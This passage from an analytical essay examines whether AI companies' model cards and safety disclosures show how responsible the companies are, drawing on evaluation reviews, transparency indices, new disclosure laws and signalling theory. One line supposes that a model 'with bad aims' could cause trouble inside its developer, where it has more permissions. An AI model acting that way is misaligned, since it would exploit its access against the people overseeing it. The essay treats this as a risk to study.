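Once a model is released, outsiders can run their own tests. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released a week after Gemini 3 Pro, topped the center's safety rankings. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said Gemini did worse than GPT, Claude and Grok on measures including deception and help with bioweapons. The research group FAR.AI tested whether models will try to persuade people to take extreme positions, and reported in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that Gemini had got worse while GPT and Claude had improved. These tests can partly replace the missing figures on how often a model tries to manipulate people, but they come too late to inform the release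 and can't show what the company knew when it approved the model.

### What other companies leave out

Google DeepMind's competitors leave similar gaps. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the scorecard that Shah likes best, reviewed reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He found that the companies published many test results but usually didn't explain why those results showed that a model was safe.

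OpenAI's report on its o3 model is his clearest example. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but could not yet do so. It published four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was close to its ceiling. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. A model that was already dangerous could just as easily have produced results like these, and OpenAI didn't say what result would have changed its conclusion.

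Stein-Perlman found that Google DeepMind reported results from six multiple-choice tests on weapons-related knowledge but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons but didn't explain how it had decided. For one set of hacking exercises, it said only that Claude Opus 4 had done "generally" better than an earlier model, which had passed two out of three.

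He also argues that the companies often underestimate their models' abilities by testing them badly. A company might withhold useful tools from the model or allow it only one attempt when real users could try several times. On one of Meta's hacking tests, other researchers raised the success rate from 5% to 100% with a better setup. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research tasks rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Neither change involved a new model, so readers who don't know how a company ran a test can learn little from the score.

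Shah praises Stein-Perlman's attention to detail, so he can't easily dismiss this complaint as careless reading. But Stein-Perlman isn't sure how much the problem matters. In a comment below the review, he says he doesn't expect test results to affect companies' safeguards or release decisions much. If he is right, outsiders could read a perfect account of the tests and still learn little about how the company makes those decisions.

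Readers also need to know who ran a test and under what conditions. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Reuel and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier models, some written by the developers and some by outside testers. They gave a report 0 for saying nothing on a subject, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a thorough account. They judged only the reporting, so a report could get full marks on outside review by openly justifying why there was none.

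The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on their limitations (1.30) and on what they had evaluated (1.25). They scored much lower on how much access and time testers had (0.35), and lowest on how the company chose and paid the testers (0.15). Without that information, readers can't tell whether testers reported no problem because there was none, because they had only a few days, or because they wanted to be hired again.

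Scores also varied between documents from the same company, so it is risky to judge a company by just one. Google's four documents scored between 0.56 and 1.44, the highest score in the sample. Papers tended to score higher than cards for the same model. The paper on Meta's Llama 3 scored 1.11 and its card 0.78, while the paper on Google's Gemma 2 scored 0.67 and its card 0.56. This fits Shah's claim that papers are the better place for detail, and someone who reads only the cards may therefore underrate a company.

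The broadest measure is Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Each year, a team led by Stanford researchers scores developers of foundation models, which are large, general models that companies build other products on. Each developer gets a score out of 100 for how much it discloses about matters such as where it got its data, what its model can do and how people use it. The 13 companies in the 2025 edition averaged 41, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition.

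It is hard to say how much of that fall is real. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition, is the first to change the original indicators. The researchers added new ones, made several others harder to satisfy, and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek. They probably had good reasons, as Google DeepMind may have had for revising its weapons standard, but both revisions make it harder for readers to compare results with the year before.

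A company's score may also depend on how much it cooperates with the researchers. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports, including Google and OpenAI. The researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. In the 2024 edition, developers disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of about 17 indicators each, so taking part can make a large difference to a company's score.

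A company can answer a disclosure question without giving the information requested. Asked how it gets the data for its models, Google replied that it uses "most of these industry methods" and listed broad types of content, such as web documents and images. That answer scored 0 in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* because Google hadn't said which methods it used. Mowshowitz has a similar complaint about the Gemini 3 Pro report, which lists safeguards that Google's defences "may include".

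Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and much less on industry-wide incentives. If so, a company's score is evidence about the company itself, which could help predict its conduct. But the same article describes a major reshuffle among the leading companies. If openness reflected a lasting trait, the ranking should be fairly steady, though the new indicators may explain some of the change. The Index also covers much that has little to do with danger, so a company can score well without showing how it would handle a model that could help build a weapon.

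### A late card and a thin one

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. In early April Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. By 9 June, when Stein-Perlman published his review, Google had also released results from its tests for dangerous abilities. A long technical report followed on 17 June, the day the model became generally available.

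On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI released an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it made at the Seoul summit. They said releasing the model without details of its safety testing set a dangerous precedent. Google told *Time* that it was keeping its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

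Google's defence mostly concerns whether it tested the model, while the letter was largely about when it told the public, and a company can test on time but publish late. Shah thinks requiring tests before each release can make the tests worse, because staff then have a strong reason to make them quick. He told 80,000 Hours that Google DeepMind sets its alerts well below the level it considers dangerous, so that a test from a month earlier, or of the previous model, can cover a new release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* similarly relies on the results for Gemini 3 Pro because Flash is the less capable model.

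That reasoning is less reassuring for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was more capable than the models before it. The Gemini 3 Pro report lists it as one of the two models that first set off the company's hacking alert. The public could use it for three weeks without a model card, so even if Google's staff knew enough to be confident in their decision, outsiders had nothing to check it against.

A late model card can be informative even if nobody intended the card as a signal. How informative it is depends on how much more often opportunistic companies are late than careful ones. Suppose 60% of opportunistic companies publish late, and so do 40% of careful ones, because their staff are busy or they regard the release as a trial. If an observer starts at even odds, a late card lowers the probability that the company is careful from 50% to only 40%. The evidence would be much stronger if the company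 had also skipped the tests, or had held the card back because of the results. Outsiders can seldom tell these cases apart at the time.

Google's lateness is also hard to treat as a lasting trait, because it published the Gemini 3 Pro report in November 2025, the same month it released the model. After Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026, Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google had run its frontier safety tests but published only a quick summary. Google had published more detail in November, though he had complained then too about how little there was.

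Cards for smaller models can contain even less detail. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.7 Flash refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on the model's limitations. That card refers them to the one for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which refers them to the one for Gemini 3 Flash. This is a reasonable way to record that little has changed since the last decision, but a poor way to warn readers of a change.

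A gap in a model card is most informative when the company could have filled it easily and safely. Google DeepMind has good reasons not to publish its questions about weapons, and some reason not to describe a test it is still building. Leaving out the baseline for a persuasion study, or the result under last year's standard, is harder to excuse. Stein-Perlman thinks it should also be easy for companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. In June 2025 he found that explanation largely missing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so its absence gives outsiders a reason to doubt all three companies but doesn't help them choose between the three.

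## What disclosure costs a company, and what changes when the law requires it

Outsiders can't infer much from an omission in a model card without knowing what including the information would have cost. A thorough card takes staff time and can delay a launch, embarrass the company, attract regulators, give away trade secrets or spread dangerous knowledge. Spence's reasoning implies that a cost makes the card informative only if it is higher for an opportunistic company than for a careful one, and several of these costs aren't.

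### Who bears which cost

Disclosure takes more staff time at an opportunistic company than at a careful one only if the opportunistic company has to run tests it would otherwise have skipped. Even a careful company needs extra time to prepare a test for publication. Perault argues in *AI Model Facts*, an essay for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that disclosure rules burden startups most because they may have no compliance team or general counsel, while a large platform may have thousands of lawyers. His employer invests in startups, but the point is sound, so a small company's model card may lack detail more because the company has few staff than because it is opportunistic.

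Disclosure can embarrass a careful company more than an opportunistic one, because the careful company looks harder for problems. This complicates the case for embarrassment as the most useful cost of disclosure, which is that a company with more to hide loses more by being open. Suppose two companies have equally flawed models, and one test in ten turns up something embarrassing. The careful company runs 40 tests and has four bad results to report, while the opportunistic one runs 10 and has one. If readers count the problems and ignore the number of tests, honesty makes the careful company look worse.

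Attention from regulators probably hurts an opportunistic company more than a careful one. The careful company already does most of what sensible rules would require, and it benefits if its rivals have to do the same. It may still have reason to worry, because inspectors could disagree with its judgement about what is safe, and a government that understood how powerful the models were might go well beyond safety rules, for instance by merging the companies into a national project. A company can avoid publicity by briefing officials privately, but then the public can't count the briefing in its favour.

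Trade secrets are worth most to whichever company is ahead, however responsible it is. There may also be a safety reason to guard them. Shah told 80,000 Hours that because companies are racing each other, they might need to keep their advances in training methods from spreading, though he is fairly uncertain about this. A careful company that accepted this argument would publish less about its methods.

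Careful companies are probably more reluctant than opportunistic ones to publish hazardous details. If a card helps someone build a weapon, other people suffer most of the harm, and careful companies care more about that. Shah says that much of what Google DeepMind learns from its weapons tests is dangerous to share, and that many outside evaluators probably protect information less well than Google. So a very short section on biological weapons could come from a company that did excellent testing and withheld the details, or from one that did hardly any testing.

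### The trouble with release-day deadlines

A week's delay costs both kinds of company the same sales. Shah says that rushing can spoil tests before a release, and it can spoil the card too. Safety researchers also end up working on whatever they can finish before the launch.

Release day may also be the wrong time to report on a model's safety, because employees have often used the model for some time before customers get it. Shah points out that a model with bad aims could more easily cause trouble inside the company, where it has more permissions, and a report tied to public release doesn't cover a model that the company keeps for its own use.

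Companies could instead report every quarter, or within a month of a release, and include any unreleased model that is well ahead of the ones on sale. With some delay allowed, they would also reveal less about coming products. But people would sometimes use a model before its report came out. That is tolerable while each model is a modest step beyond the last and the company keeps a safety margin, but not if progress suddenly speeds up. Quarterly reports might also have fewer readers. Wiblin told Shah that people read model cards because they are excited about a new model.

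Fixed reporting dates would make it easier to judge a company's character, because the company could no longer blame a sparse report on the pressure of launch week.

### Paying to look serious

Shah objects to making sacrifices as a signal, partly because a company can do so little at once. He says a model like Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, and a change made for one can upset others in unexpected ways. Google DeepMind can attempt only a few of the many possible safety improvements at a time, and anything it does for show competes with those few. Wiblin, summing up the point, agreed that a significant part of the resources for such actions would come from the safety team itself.

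Shah also thinks that rewarding visible effort teaches companies to measure their effort and neglect the results. In his example, a company truthfully announces that it spent 1,000 hours working out what to do with a model, even though its staff ran the model, looked at the output and ignored it, then hired contractors and ignored them too.

He also worries that the more a company has to say things that will satisfy people looking for commitment, the less plainly he can say which work he thinks matters and why. His own job is at issue, but he is well placed to notice the effect.

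Wiblin replied that people may ask for displays because they are easier to see and grade. Outsiders often can't judge, as Shah can, whether a company is doing the right thing on the merits. Shah remained deeply sceptical of any grade based on things he wouldn't defend as mattering for safety, even with experts doing the grading.

A signal doesn't have to be wasteful, because only the difference in what it costs each company matters, and useful work can make that difference larger than waste does. Suppose a trial of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work costs 5. A careful company will act on the result, which is worth 4 to it, so the trial costs it only 1 overall. An opportunistic company has no use for the result and bears the full 5. If outsiders can see who ran the trial, they can tell the two companies apart whenever trust is worth between 1 and 5, because only the careful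 company gains by running it. A display that costs 5 and produces nothing costs both companies the same, so it can't distinguish them. Shah's 1,000 hours would be a poor signal because they would do little for safety, so a careful company would recover little of their cost.

Shah makes this kind of argument from a costly signal in the 80,000 Hours interview. As evidence that the people running Google DeepMind care about safety, he says the company had an AGI safety team well before he joined and spent money on it that it didn't need to spend. Besides serving as a signal, the team does research.

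All this depends on outsiders being able to check that a trial took place. If they can't, an opportunistic company can claim to have run one without paying for it. Proving it costs extra, because the company has to write up the trial or show auditors around. If that adds 1 to the bill, the careful company now pays 2, half of it to convince other people. Shah separates work that matters from costs paid for show, and this spending doesn't clearly fit either category. Yet the remedy he favours most, outside auditors with real access, requires a good deal of it.

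His objection therefore applies much more strongly to requests for visible effort than to requests for proof of useful work. Wiblin's reply explains why outsiders grade what they can see, but it is weak when they can see only the hours worked, because companies will then supply hours whether or not the work is useful. Neither man estimated how much safety work model cards currently displace, so it is hard to tell how serious the problem is.

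### When a good company can afford silence

A company that knows it will act responsibly may see little need to publish more, because publishing wouldn't change how it behaves and some kinds of disclosure are expensive. It might sincerely conclude that its staff's time is better spent on other work, and people who already trust the company could reasonably accept that.

Silence can even be a sign of quality. *Too Cool for School?* (2002), by Nick Feltovich, Richmond Harbaugh and Ted To, introduced this idea as countersignalling. In their theory, middling senders send a costly signal to distinguish themselves from poor ones, and the best senders distinguish themselves from the middling ones by not sending it. This works only if the audience has some other information, even if unreliable, about who is good.

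Suppose an AI company gains 10 if people think it is excellent, 5 if they think it is middling, and nothing if they think it is poor. A thorough card costs a poor company 6 and an excellent or middling one 2. Officials who have seen inside the companies also tell people what they think. They always praise an excellent company, praise a middling one a quarter of the time, and never praise a poor one.

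The middling company publishes a card because the card earns it 5 and costs 2, leaving 3. If it stayed silent, it would earn 10 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 2.5. The excellent company stays silent because the officials' favorable opinion already earns it 10, and a card would only make it look middling. The poor company also stays silent, because publishing a card would cost more than the card would earn.

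Without the officials, the excellent company's silence looks the same as the poor company's. The public is close to that position with AI companies, since most of what it knows about their safety work comes from the companies themselves. It would already have to know that a company was excellent before it could excuse the company for not showing it. An opportunistic company can also announce that it thought hard about transparency and decided against more of it, since saying so takes little effort. A government institute that tests models and talks to the staff might be able to judge whether a company's silence is excusable, but an ordinary reader of model cards can't.

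If a responsible company shows that it can publish its results without much trouble, governments will find it easier to demand the same of its rivals. Some useful disclosures take little extra work, such as giving officials test results that the company has already collected.

### What the law now demands

Governments have started to take part of this choice away from companies. California's SB 53 is in force, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is about to be, and the EU has its AI Act and a code of practice that spells out how to comply. This is how they stand in December 2026:

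| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| What the public gets with a new model | Summaries of the company's catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | The same | Summaries where necessary |
| What officials get | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every quarter | The same | A full report on the model, with updates |
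| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The main duties in the two American laws apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Companies must publish how much outside evaluators were involved. Anything beyond the minimum is "encouraged, but not required". A company may remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

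California and New York both forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and both can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that late changes to SB 53 lowered the maximum fine from $10 million and exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an amendment also cut New York's fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million.

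New York is preparing to enforce what remains. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, and that registration failures can bring a further penalty of $1,000 a day. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* adds that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help the state review companies' frameworks, and that an Illinois law taking effect the same day as New York's will require independent audits.

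The EU code is formally voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply to developers whether or not they sign the code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document based mainly on the code, shows how a company might comply. Its imaginary developer assesses the risks of hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation before it puts a model on the market. The developer normally repeats the full assessment every six months for its most capable models, and it gives independent evaluators access to model versions with few safeguards.

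### What is left for a voluntary card to show

Once the law requires every large developer to publish a card, outsiders can no longer tell companies apart by whether they publish one. Companies can distinguish themselves only by what they publish beyond the minimum.

Both states set a low minimum for disclosure. A bare score, such as Google DeepMind's 0 out of 13 on its newer hacking test, would probably count as a summary of a result. Neither state requires a company to say how far the model got in each challenge, or how it would have done under last year's standard. Disclosing such details is still voluntary, and Perault thinks companies may compete to do it, as search and social media companies came to do with reports on how they moderate content.

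But the law can also make the extra detail easier to copy. In the earlier example, a thorough card cost a careful company 2 and an opportunistic one 6, so when trust was worth 4, only the careful company published one. Suppose the legal minimum costs them 1 and 3. Since both must spend that anyway, a thorough card costs the careful company only 1 more and the opportunistic one 3 more. With trust still worth 4, both now publish thorough cards, and the cards no longer distinguish them. The law has, however, made the opportunistic company run some of the tests it didn't want to pay for. That is probably good for safety, even though outsiders can no longer tell which company would have run them voluntarily.

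The two state laws also keep release day as the deadline for public disclosures. They require quarterly reports on the risks of internal use, but companies send those to officials in confidence. The public therefore sees the disclosures that companies are most likely to rush.

Fines make lying more expensive, but only slightly in the American states. A $1 million fine won't deter a company from making a false safety claim that earns it $10 million worth of trust, even if the company is certain to be fined. The fine hardly matters to the hypothetical company facing a three-month delay that would cost billions. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and a court ruling that the company had misled the public would probably hurt it more than the fine. The EU's maximum fine is much larger. At 3% of yearly revenue, it would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

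The rules that make lies easier to discover may do more to deter lying than the fines. SB 53 forbids companies to retaliate against employees who assess safety risks and report violations to the attorney general, so an opportunistic company that wants to misdescribe a test now has to worry that the people who ran it will report it. The five-year rule means that the unredacted version should still exist if someone investigates.

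The good-faith exemption doesn't resolve the hardest case, in which a company raises a danger threshold just before its model would have crossed it. The exemption will probably protect a sincere change of mind from a fine, as it ought to, but outsiders won't be able to tell it from an insincere one unless an employee or an internal message exposes the difference. Both states require a company to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and give its reasons, so critics at least have something to examine.

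Safety frameworks may become more revealing than model cards under these laws. A company that broke its framework once risked little more than embarrassment, but now it can also be fined for breaking a specific promise. The National Law Review advises developers to make sure their public commitments match their testing and release practices. They can do that by improving their practices or by writing vaguer commitments, and an opportunistic company has more reason to choose vagueness. Lawyers at a careful company may also recommend vagueness, so a vague framework is weak evidence against a company. A specific framework is better evidence in a company's favour than it was when breaking it was legal.

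The ban on misleading statements has a similar effect on cards. Each extra sentence about catastrophic risk gives the attorney general another statement to challenge, so both kinds of company have a new reason to write only the minimum. Adding detail is less risky for a company that has done the work and described it honestly than for one that hasn't. If voluntary detail becomes rarer for this reason, the detail that remains should be better evidence about the companies that publish it.

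## Why honesty at low stakes may not last

A company that now publishes far more honest detail than the law requires may still stop once its models are dangerous. An opportunistic company has selfish reasons to be honest while it has little to gain from lying. Joel Sobel modelled those reasons in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985).

In Sobel's model, a listener relies on an informant without knowing whether the informant is a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The listener can judge only by whether earlier reports were accurate, so even an enemy has reason to report accurately for a while. When enough is at stake, the enemy lies, taking advantage of the trust built up by the earlier reports. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) applies the idea to politics, where an enemy may act like a friend for years to get better opportunities later.

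### What a clean record is worth

Suppose outsiders' trust is worth 10 a year to an AI company, and the company values each year's benefit at 0.9 times the previous year's. Keeping that trust is worth 9 next year, 8.1 the year after, and so on, for a total of 90. If outsiders catch the company hiding a safety problem, it loses all 90.

An opportunistic company hides a problem only if it would gain more than 90 by doing so, so it will disclose a problem when hiding it would gain 5 and hide one when that would gain 200. A careful company discloses both, so the two companies' records are identical until hiding a problem would gain more than 90. An observer who starts at even odds that a company is careful, and then sees it publish ten years of honest model cards, giving up a gain of about 5 each time, should still be at even odds. The observer would learn more from a single honest disclosure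 in which the company gave up 100 than from all ten years of model cards.

The cutoff of 90 applies only if outsiders always find out. If they discover only half of such lies, the company loses 45 on average by lying, so it will lie whenever hiding something is worth more than 45. An opportunistic company should therefore start lying first where outsiders find its claims hardest to check, such as in reports of whether its models can help someone build biological weapons.

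Trust can also become more valuable. If it comes to be worth 30 a year, keeping it is worth 270, and the company now discloses the problem it would have hidden for 200. The observer still can't tell whether the company is careful, but may not need to, since an opportunist with enough to lose acts the same way. But a growing business usually also has more to gain from hiding problems. If that gain triples too, from 200 to 600, the company lies again. So the forecast Wiblin described could hold even for opportunistic companies if the value of trust keeps up with the gain from hiding problems, but nobody knows whether it will.

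A careful company could try to prove itself by giving up more than an opportunist would. *Promises, Promises* (1989) makes this argument about governments. Businesses can't tell whether a government wants to reform the economy or is only pretending to because foreign aid depends on it, so a sincere government may have to reform much further than it would otherwise have chosen. Similarly, an AI company would have to give up more than 90, partly to convince people, which is close to what Shah refuses to do. A careful company whose models are harmless may not have that chance, because it has no problem worth 90 to hide.

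### Good behaviour while bigger prizes lie ahead

An opportunistic company has the most reason to look careful when it expects its best opportunities to come later. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, study a related problem in which the person with hidden motives receives the advice and makes the decisions, such as an investor who takes advice from a financial adviser. If a biased decision-maker acts on the bias, the adviser notices and never gives useful advice again.

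In one model, when the possible conflict of interest is large, both sides do best by starting with minor decisions and moving on to more important ones, because a biased decision-maker will behave well early on to reach the later decisions. In one version, the right decision is always either 0 or 1, and a biased decision-maker wants it to be 1 higher. Each decision then has to matter four times as much as the one before, so over three rounds the last decision accounts for 16/21 of the total stakes, or about 76%. No decisions follow it, so anyone still hiding a bias acts on it in that round.

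Good behaviour in the early rounds is still some evidence that a decision-maker is unbiased. Suppose there are two rounds, and 75 out of 100 decision-makers are biased. In the model, 50 of those 75 act on their bias in the first round and reveal it. Of the 50 who behave well in that round, 25 are unbiased, so good behaviour raises the probability of being unbiased from 25% to 50%. The other 25 exploit the adviser in the second round, when the stakes are four times as high.

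The stakes in AI may rise steeply. An opportunistic company that expects AI to become enormously valuable has a strong reason to protect its reputation now, while its models can't do much harm. A company that talks constantly about how powerful AI will be and publishes excellent model cards could therefore be careful, or it could be an opportunist waiting for the stakes to rise. An opportunist that expected little from AI would have less reason to wait.

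Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) say that in research on advisers who build up trust, the adviser typically earns trust first, then exploits it and loses it. In their model, a spy holds back from using secret information so that the target will think the spy knows nothing and will act more openly. The target learns the truth only after the spy has used the information. Learning the truth that late is tolerable when the loss is a bad investment. But if an AI company's first serious lie concerns a model that can help build a weapon, the public may stop trusting the company too late to prevent the harm.

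### When the end is in sight

Keeping trust is worth 90 only if the company expects to need it indefinitely. If trust will be worth nothing after five more years, keeping it is worth about 37. The company would then hide a problem to gain 50, which it wouldn't do if keeping trust were worth 90. An AI company might expect to stop needing trust because it is running out of money, because it thinks the government will take it over, or because it expects its own AI to make it so powerful that other people's opinions no longer matter.

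If everyone knows when a series of encounters will end, good behaviour can, in theory, break down long before then. The economist Reinhard Selten imagined a chain store that faces a new competitor in one town after another. It could start a ruinous price war in the first town to deter the rest. But in the last town it has no one left to deter, so it won't fight there. Everyone knows this, so a fight in the second-to-last town would deter no one either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so the chain has no reason to fight even in the first.

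Real companies do seem to care about their reputations, and Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, explained how that could be rational. They added the assumption that competitors see a small chance that the chain is one of the few that would fight a price war even at a loss. An ordinary chain then has reason to fight early on, so that competitors will mistake it for one of those, and it stops only as the end approaches. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published a similar explanation the same year, in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*.

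In the AI version, outsiders' belief that some companies might be truly careful can be enough to make opportunistic companies imitate the careful ones for most of the time available. So if every leading company behaves well while models are fairly harmless, it doesn't follow that most of them are careful.

AI companies don't know when trust will stop mattering, if it ever does. Salonen and Wiberg note that players often know a game must end without knowing how many moves are left, and that a model can represent this uncertainty as a probability. Suppose a company cares equally about every year but thinks there is a 10% chance each year that trust will stop mattering. Keeping trust is then worth 90, just as before. If its leaders come to believe that AI is moving faster and raise that chance to 40%, keeping trust is worth only 15. The company will now hide problems that it would have disclosed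 the year before, even though its character and the gain from lying haven't changed. Outsiders would have seen no sign of the shift except, perhaps, remarks in interviews about how soon powerful AI would arrive.

### Promises that a sincere company would break

A company can also break its word without ever having been opportunistic. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem, known as time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. It sincerely announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the best thing to do. Builders expect this, so they build anyway.

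Xandri (2013) explains in *Credible Reforms* that people deciding whether to trust a policymaker look beyond her intentions on the day of the announcement to the incentives she will face after they have trusted her.

A careful AI company might promise to hold back any model that crosses a danger threshold, expecting its rivals to do the same, which would keep the risk of a disaster at 1%. Two years later, its model could cross the threshold when a less careful rival is about to release something similar. If the company now estimates the risk at 3% if it releases its own model and stays ahead, and 4% if it waits and lets the rival take the lead, then it would break its promise even if it cared only about safety.

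The company may be right, which makes this reasoning harder to guard against than greed. But its estimates depend heavily on how it compares itself with its rival, and leaders are likely to judge their own company favorably. The rival's leaders may have reasoned the same way and concluded that the world is safer with them in front. If both companies release for this reason, neither has become less sincere. An opportunistic company can also use the argument, and outsiders would have trouble telling its reasons from the careful company's.

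Even if model cards identify careful companies perfectly, they may not predict how those companies will act when the stakes are high, because of time inconsistency. A careful company won't accept a large loss that it believes would make the harm it wants to prevent more likely.

Kydland and Prescott's remedy was to bind policymakers with rules. An AI company can partly bind itself. Its safety framework could state in advance whether its promises still hold if rivals break theirs, which would be less reassuring than an unconditional promise but easier to believe. AI companies have already weakened some of their written promises, so an unconditional one is less reliable than it looks. The company could also tell its staff exactly what would make it stop and ask them to hold it to that. A law that binds every competitor addresses the problem more directly, because a careful company no longer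 has to fear what the others will do while it waits.

### New leaders, investors and rivals

All these models treat a company as one person whose preferences stay the same. But the people who decide about a dangerous model may not be the people who wrote the model card five years earlier. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that a company is careful today, and that each year a careful company has a 10% chance of coming under opportunistic leadership. If opportunistic companies never become careful, the observer should be only 53% sure after five years that the company is careful. A very good model card could raise the initial 90%, but it wouldn't slow the decline.

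New investment can change how a company behaves even if nobody leaves. Training the largest models is extremely expensive, and the investors and cloud companies that pay for it expect a return. A company that needs another round of funding next spring can feel pressure to skip a test without being told to, because its leaders know that a three-month delay could make the money harder to raise.

Formal control of a company can also turn out to mean little. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board, which had the legal authority to choose who ran the company, dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Within a week Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. Reading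 OpenAI's GPT-4 system card that autumn would not have shown how weak the board's control was.

Competition affects which companies stay in the race as well as how they behave. Rosenstock's argument about large sacrifices suggests that the most cautious companies might fall behind before models become dangerous. If they do, companies that compromised along the way will make the high-stakes decisions. Caution and profit often lead to the same decisions, because customers pay for reliable models and some safety research also improves the product. Some critics therefore seem to overstate the problem when they argue that only companies that pursue profit above all else can stay at the front. But caution and profit are least likely to lead to the same decisions when the stakes are high.

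### What might make good conduct last

A company's early conduct can shape its later conduct even if it reveals nothing about character. A company that promises to take safety seriously will attract some people who care about it, and those people can make the promise harder to abandon.

In the earlier example, an opportunistic company lied because hiding a problem gained it 200 and keeping trust was worth only 90. Suppose 40 researchers joined because of its safety promises, all of them would quit over the lie, and the company loses 3 for each one who leaves. It would now lose 210 by lying, 90 from lost trust and 120 from lost staff, so it tells the truth. Staff who could report the lie also make discovery more likely. An observer who saw the company hire those researchers would be right to expect better behaviour from it, even if its leaders had hired them purely for show.

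A company that breaks promises to its employees can lose many of them. In the early 1990s, many key people left the investment bank First Boston for its rival Merrill Lynch after Archibald Cox Jr. failed to pay the high bonuses he had promised. Those people had lost their own money, whereas an AI researcher who resigns over a broken promise to the public may have to give up shares worth a fortune.

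The revolt at OpenAI also counts against this argument. Staff showed that they could overrule the board by threatening to leave together, but they used that power to bring back the chief executive. Whether staff make a company more careful depends on what most of them want when the stakes are high, and by then the people who joined for safety reasons may be a small minority. Those who remain can persuade themselves that they do more good inside the company than outside it. They may also learn which objections their managers don't want to hear and stop raising them, without anybody telling them to.

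Practice can also shorten the time a company needs to prepare its safeguards. If the hypothetical company with a dangerous model had rehearsed its safeguards on earlier models, with contractors already under agreement and a clear rule about who signs off, it might need one month to get them ready instead of three. Waiting for them would then cost it about a third as much. This helps with careful and opportunistic companies alike, because it reduces the temptation to release the model without them. But procedures can also become empty routine, and a committee that has approved 20 harmless models in a row has had no practice at refusing one.

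Writing a serious safety assessment also takes skills that a company can't acquire in a week. Someone has to know which tests matter and how to draw out the model's full capabilities, and has to recognise when a result is reassuring only because the test was bad. Wiblin's observers have a good point here, and it holds up against most of the objections that follow from Sobel's model. A company that has never published a competent assessment probably won't be able to produce one in a hurry when a model is dangerous, however good its intentions. Competent assessments in the past are weaker evidence that a company will act well when the stakes are high, because it can ignore its evaluators or tell them to keep quiet.

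So a poor disclosure record may predict a company's conduct more reliably than a good one. Good model cards are evidence that a company can act well, but outsiders still have to judge whether it will want to. A poor record can mislead when a company does strong work in private and publishes little of it, as Shah says Google DeepMind does on weapons.

### Will model cards get worse?

A forecaster predicted in 2026 that model cards will get worse by default as AI becomes more dangerous, partly for reasons that have nothing to do with dishonesty. AI systems will write more of the cards, and the forecaster suspects that quality will dip before it recovers, because companies will start relying on AI when its work is passable but not yet good enough to rely on safely. The forecaster also expects companies to run more of their tests on versions of a model that came before the one they release.

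Outsiders will find the cards harder to check, too. They will have less time to study each one before the model, or its successor, could do serious damage. The cards will also rest more often on information the company won't share, because faster research will give companies more technical secrets, and competition and security will give them more reason to guard those secrets.

The forecaster's main worry is that companies will have more reason to mislead. As the real risk rises, a company that wants to call it low has to stray further from the truth. Governments will be more worried and readier to intervene, so an honest card could lead to the company being slowed down or stopped. The companies will also see more clearly what they stand to lose by slowing down. On this account they will want to keep several audiences in the dark:

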